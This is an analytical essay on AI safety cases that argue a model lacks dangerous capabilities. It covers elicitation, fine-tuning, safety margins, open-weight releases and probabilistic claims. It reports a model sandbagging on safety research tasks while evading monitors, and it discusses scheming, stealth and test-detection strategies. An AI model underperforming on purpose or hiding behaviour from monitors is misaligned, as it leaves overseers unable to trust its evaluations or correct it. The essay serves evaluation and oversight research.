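Nobody can yet certify that a large language model lacks a broad, dangerous skill, so a developer who wants to argue that a model lacks one has to rely on evidence. Other industries have long used safety cases to argue from evidence. The UK formally introduced them for its nuclear industry in 1965, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes how engineers there and elsewhere keep a case up to date from the start of development until they retire the system.

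### Where the search enters the argument

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out a detailed inability argument for cyberattacks. A developer who follows their template argues in four steps:

1. Choose the risk models. Each combines an attacker, a kind of attack and a target, such as a person without technical training who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer tests at least the easiest attacks, on the reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere.
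2. Choose test tasks and a threshold. The tasks might be capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string. The threshold might be the score of a cybersecurity apprentice.
3. Show that the model scores below the threshold.
4. Show that the low score does not come from poor elicitation. Goemans and colleagues consider two ways it could: the evaluators did not try hard enough, or the model was sandbagging.

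A failed white-box search is mainly evidence for the claim in step 4 that better elicitation would not have changed the result. In step 3, the developer also compares the search's best score, M, with the threshold. But the search does not support the first two steps, which amount to the extrapolation premise. If the exercises leave out a skill that attackers would use, even a perfect search for the highest score on them would not reveal that skill.

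Goemans and colleagues count fine-tuning as evidence against both insufficient effort and sandbagging, but they list reasons this evidence might mislead. A government may be able to train the model on a private collection of software flaws. The demonstrations used for training may show a strategy that does not suit the model, or what the model learns may not carry over to new tasks. Evaluators can follow public leaderboards for better elicitation methods, but some groups have reasons to keep their improvements secret.

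In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that models at the time could sandbag strategically, but a developer can't assume this today. OpenAI warns in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026 and quoted by the news outlet Transformer, that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it." Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that Astra underperformed on some safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. A safety case therefore needs separate support for the claim that the model is not sandbagging, although the reported underperformance is not evidence that Astra hid a dangerous ability from an evaluation.

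Redwood Research suggests three kinds of support besides fine-tuning. The developer could show that the model cannot work out how to sandbag, that its scores follow the trend set by earlier models, or that it fails on hard problems rather than easy ones. The first would be difficult to show for a model as capable as Astra. The other two are possible, but they offer weak support when nobody can predict the normal level of the ability being tested.

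Google DeepMind has published an inability argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argues that a model could cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic awareness of its own situation. It then uses test results to argue that Gemini lacks at least one of these abilities. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months looking for weaknesses in the argument and reported their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini does not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks them in deployment.

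Some of the problems they found are unrelated to elicitation. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone acting stealthily. If one bad change can do this much damage under ordinary oversight, a low stealth score does not rule out severe harm. DeepMind also did not specify whether "the model" included tools, long-term memory and a scaffold, so readers can't tell whether the tests covered the system that employees would use.

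*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a later safety case that builds on DeepMind's but relies mainly on oversight and other safeguards. The paper acknowledges that tools and accumulated memory might give the deployed system a stealth ability that the tested model lacked. Many such objections would defeat a safety case that relied only on inability, and according to the paper there are strong reasons to remove the inability branch altogether.

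### Four claims of rising strength

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it can solve 50% of a set of hacking tasks. After a long search over prompts, activations and weights, the best score on held-out tasks is 12%. The developer could then write any of these in the safety case:

- **The search record:** "With the methods and budget in Appendix A, we found no way to make the model solve more than 12% of the held-out tasks."
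- **The weaker-actor claim:** "Until our next evaluation on 1 March, nobody who has fewer resources than we did, and who can use the model only through our service, will get it to solve 50% of these tasks."
- **The probability claim:** "We estimate a probability below 5% that any method within the limits in Appendix A would get the model to solve 50% of these tasks."
- **The inability claim:** "No method within the limits in Appendix A would get the model to solve 50% of these tasks."

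Any careful developer can defend the search record today, because it describes something that happened and another team with the same access can repeat the search. But the record is useful only if the appendix describes the search space, the surrogate objective, the number of runs and the computation used. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether the developer spent a month fine-tuning the model or an afternoon prompting it.

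The weaker-actor claim depends on the substitution argument, in which the evaluators stand in for the attackers. The claim can be true even if the model has the capability, as long as nobody in the stated group can elicit it. The developer has to describe that group, add up its members' efforts, keep the weights secret and test the model with the tools that users will have. For a closed model and amateur attackers, the claim is defensible today but not certain, because a weaker search can succeed by luck where a stronger one failed, and prompts have occasionally recovered more than fine-tuning did.

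Governments are much harder to defend against. Barnett and Thiergart point out that governments' capabilities are classified, so evaluators don't know what they have to outperform. They also cite experts who think determined states could already steal the weights of leading models.

The probability claim requires a starting probability that the model has the ability and a measured detection rate. Even slight doubt about whether that rate applies to the real model can matter more than the rate itself. Suppose the starting probability is 10% and the search finds 99% of planted abilities. If the same rate held for the real model, a search that found nothing would lower the probability to 0.11%. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the rate for the real model is only 10%. The average detection rate drops to 94.55%, and the probability after the search is 0.6%, more than five times as high.

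A developer can defend a rough figure, such as "below 5%", if the safety case states the assumptions behind it and shows how changing them would change the figure. Current evidence can't support a claim of "below one in a million". Goemans and colleagues avoid numerical risk thresholds because they think these would suggest a rigour that evaluators can't yet deliver.

A claim that a model is unable to do something needs a certificate. Certification is currently possible for search spaces small enough to test completely and for some small networks, but not for a language model and a skill like hacking. It is reasonable to believe that a tiny model from 2019 can't break into a well-protected server, but that belief rests on the model's size and its failure at much easier tasks, so it is a claim that success is very improbable rather than impossible.

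### Supporting the weaker-actor and probability claims

A developer can strengthen both claims by using several different kinds of methods, because a prompt search and fine-tuning are less likely to fail for the same reason than two prompt searches are. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) identifies a limit to this. If a model adopts one strategy whenever it detects a test, every result depends on that strategy, and all the methods together can't provide more information than the strategy reveals. Methods that the model can't recognise as tests, or that change the model enough to disrupt the strategy, would add more than another set of questions.

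The developer can also leave a safety margin below the danger threshold. Suppose tests on models with hidden abilities suggest that the search usually falls at most 15 percentage points short of the true ability, and that better scaffolds and training methods typically add up to 10 points between evaluations. With a danger threshold of 50%, the developer should then act on any score above 25%. A score of 12% would pass, but a score of 30% would require action even though it is well below 50%.

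Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds because evaluators can't know about every secret dataset or scaffold. But choosing the margin is hard. A new scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on one security benchmark from 5% to 71%, a gain of 66 points, which is far more than the 25-point margin in this example. A margin based on typical improvements would not cover a gain that large. Developers could allow for the largest gain on record, but adding 66 points would put even a score of zero over a 50% threshold.

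Both claims also become less reliable over time, as people find better ways to use the model. The template by Goemans and colleagues therefore includes a procedure for revising the safety case when circumstances change and another for taking the model offline in an emergency. They warn that a developer has strong incentives not to withdraw a profitable model.

A safety case may need more than an evaluation date. According to Barrett and colleagues, DeepMind has an alert threshold for each Critical Capability Level, its term for a dangerous level of ability. If a model does not reach the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next scheduled test will not reach the Critical Capability Level. But developers are trying to improve some of these abilities, because a model that understands its situation is a more useful product. Barrett and colleagues recommend that a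 safety case state which observations would make it invalid. In the example above, the developer could commit to withdrawing the weaker-actor claim if any user gets the model to solve more than 25% of the tasks.

### When the weights are public

Releasing the weights removes most of these supports. Attackers can then fine-tune the model and search its activations just as the evaluators did. The developer can't take the model offline, and nobody can enforce the limit "until our next evaluation". The evaluators have to represent everyone who will ever use the model, including people with training methods that don't exist yet, rather than one group of attackers during a fixed period.

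Wallace and colleagues faced this problem when OpenAI prepared to release gpt-oss in 2025. They considered an attacker who could train gpt-oss further but not build a similar model from scratch, and then did what such an attacker might do. They assumed the attacker had strong technical skills, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data and at least a million dollars' worth of computation.

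For biology, they rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero. They also trained it to use a web browser, and they trained it on biology questions and on laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted mistakes. Scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because the model no longer refused. The trained model scored one point higher than OpenAI o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the others. On external tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3. It still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in protocols.

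For cybersecurity, the researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, by less than the margin of error. They also tried fine-tuning on successful solutions and having the model choose among several possible next steps, but no additional method raised the score by more than four points. In five simulated networks, gpt-oss and o3 both scored zero unless they received hints.

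OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the larger model did not reach the "High" risk level in either field, "even with robust fine-tuning" (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). This is good evidence for a weaker-actor claim about 2025, because few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods. It is much weaker evidence about later users. Many of the model's failures in the hacking tasks were general, such as running out of time, misusing tools or giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a scaffold that tracks progress and divides up the work might help, and that an attacker could train the model on biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

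The comparison with o3 also depends on the earlier evaluations that OpenAI used to judge o3 below the "High" level. If those evaluations underestimated o3, showing that a model is less capable than o3 provides less reassurance.

OpenAI also argued that the release would add little to what attackers already had, since another open model scored at or near gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. This argument does not require an upper bound on gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the competing models, so they probably underestimated those models' capabilities, which would make gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. But the argument can justify a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, until open models are dangerous. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to also consider absolute risk.

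### "Cannot rule out" and the burden of proof

OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level. A model reaches this level if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and develop working exploits for them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them, without waiting for proof that the model was this capable.

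If a developer takes precautions only when testers find a dangerous ability, a weak search favours release. If it instead takes precautions until it can rule the ability out, it has a reason to pay for better elicitation, because a search that would probably have missed the ability doesn't justify dropping those precautions.

Nobody has proved that any large language model lacks the ability, so "cannot rule out" must mean more than the absence of such a proof. OpenAI rated an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather than Critical without one. Expert assessments and strong performance in preliminary tests distinguished Astra. In practice, the burden of proof shifted once there was substantial evidence of danger.

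A developer could make this rule explicit by comparing costs. Suppose that precautions would prevent the harm entirely and that the harm would cost 100 times as much as the precautions. Precautions are then worth taking whenever the probability of the capability is above 1%. A failed search with a 90% detection rate, which lowers the probability from 20% to 2.4%, would not justify dropping them. If the harm would cost only ten times as much as the precautions, the cut-off would be 10% and the same search would justify dropping them.

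Less than four weeks later, OpenAI resolved the uncertainty by reporting successful attacks in *Path to Astra* (2026). The model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them to run commands on the user's computer. It had also started from an ordinary account and gained full control of a well-protected operating system. When tested on 20 recent flaws in V8, a browser component, it found and exploited two more that were previously unknown. Evaluators can check these attacks directly, so OpenAI did not need to estimate how good its search had been. It would have needed that estimate to conclude that the model lacked the capability.

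### How much elicitation is enough

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind think there is "no clear boundary" on how much elicitation an evaluator should do, because elicitation can always be improved. They think the evaluator should aim to estimate what a motivated attacker could achieve with comparable effort. They say that putting in more effort than the attacker is probably too conservative and a poor use of resources, but they call the right amount an open question.

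Goemans and colleagues propose a stopping rule for the most demanding evaluations. Evaluators should keep improving their prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning until they see no more failures with trivial causes and further work brings little gain. Ideally, they stop only when no known method would predictably produce a large improvement. This rule guards against carelessness, but a search can also stop improving because it has reached a local optimum.

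Evaluators who only match the attackers' effort can't treat M as an upper bound on what the attackers will achieve. If the evaluators and one group of attackers search independently, with equal skill and resources, then by symmetry the attackers get the higher score half the time. With ten such groups, at least one beats the evaluators with probability 10/11, or about 91%.

The effort may still be enough if M is far below the danger threshold. If M is 12%, it hardly matters that some attackers might reach 15%, but if M is 45%, the same luck could take them past the 50% threshold. Shah and colleagues are right that extra elicitation would often be wasted, though this depends on the margin. It makes sense to start with a moderate effort and search harder only when the score is close to the threshold.

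Developers also have to say what level of attacker effort they are trying to match. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers on this point. It gave 75% to a framework that lists fine-tuning and prompt optimization among its methods and requires evaluators to extrapolate from their own resources to those of the relevant attackers. The details missing from that framework included the resources attackers were assumed to have and the amount of computation used for fine-tuning, both of which a reader needs to check a weaker-actor claim.

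### Guarantees or probabilities

Barnett and Thiergart want evidence strong enough to set an upper bound on a model's capabilities, and think that behavioural evaluations can't provide it. Some researchers who design evaluations agree, but think an upper bound is the wrong standard. They would instead forecast a range of capabilities and restrict the model if the upper end of the range, such as its 95th percentile, crosses the danger threshold. After spending a million dollars on elicitation, for example, evaluators could estimate what spending ten, a hundred or a thousand times as much would achieve, and adjust the forecast for likely improvements in methods.

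Kaur calculates how far a clean test result can support such estimates. Suppose a model gives harmful responses either at a rate p or at half that rate, and the evaluator sees none in n independent trials. The result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

If p is 1%, 138 harmless responses are enough to halve the odds. If p is 0.1%, 520 harmless responses only multiply them by 0.77. If p is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 harmless responses can't halve the odds. Kaur concludes that ordinary benchmarks can give useful assurance about common harms but not about very rare ones.

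The formula also applies to a search designed to elicit the harm. Each trial is a complete run of the search, and the two rates are the probabilities that a run succeeds if the model is dangerous and if it is not. If these are 10% and 0%, each failed run multiplies the odds by 0.9, so 22 independent failures divide them by about ten. With ordinary prompts and a harm rate of one in 100,000, the same change would take about 460,000 trials. But repeated runs of one optimizer are seldom independent, and the 10% figure has to come from test models that resemble the real one.

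The rest of the safety case needs probabilities too. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in their template as true or false, but suggest that developers could assign probabilities to the claims and use them to calculate confidence in the conclusion. If an argument needs ten independent claims and each is 95% likely, the probability that all ten are true is only about 60%. Many of these claims are about attackers, tasks and deployment, so much of the doubt would remain even with better optimization.

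Probabilistic forecasts also depend on future improvements resembling past ones. An evaluator who saw GPT-4 Turbo's score rise gradually with better prompts might have predicted further gradual gains and missed the jump from the new scaffold. Developers can test their forecasts by recording each one and later comparing it with the best result anyone gets from the same model. If these results exceed the forecast's 95th percentile much more often than one time in twenty, the ranges are too narrow, and the developer should widen them before using them in another safety case.
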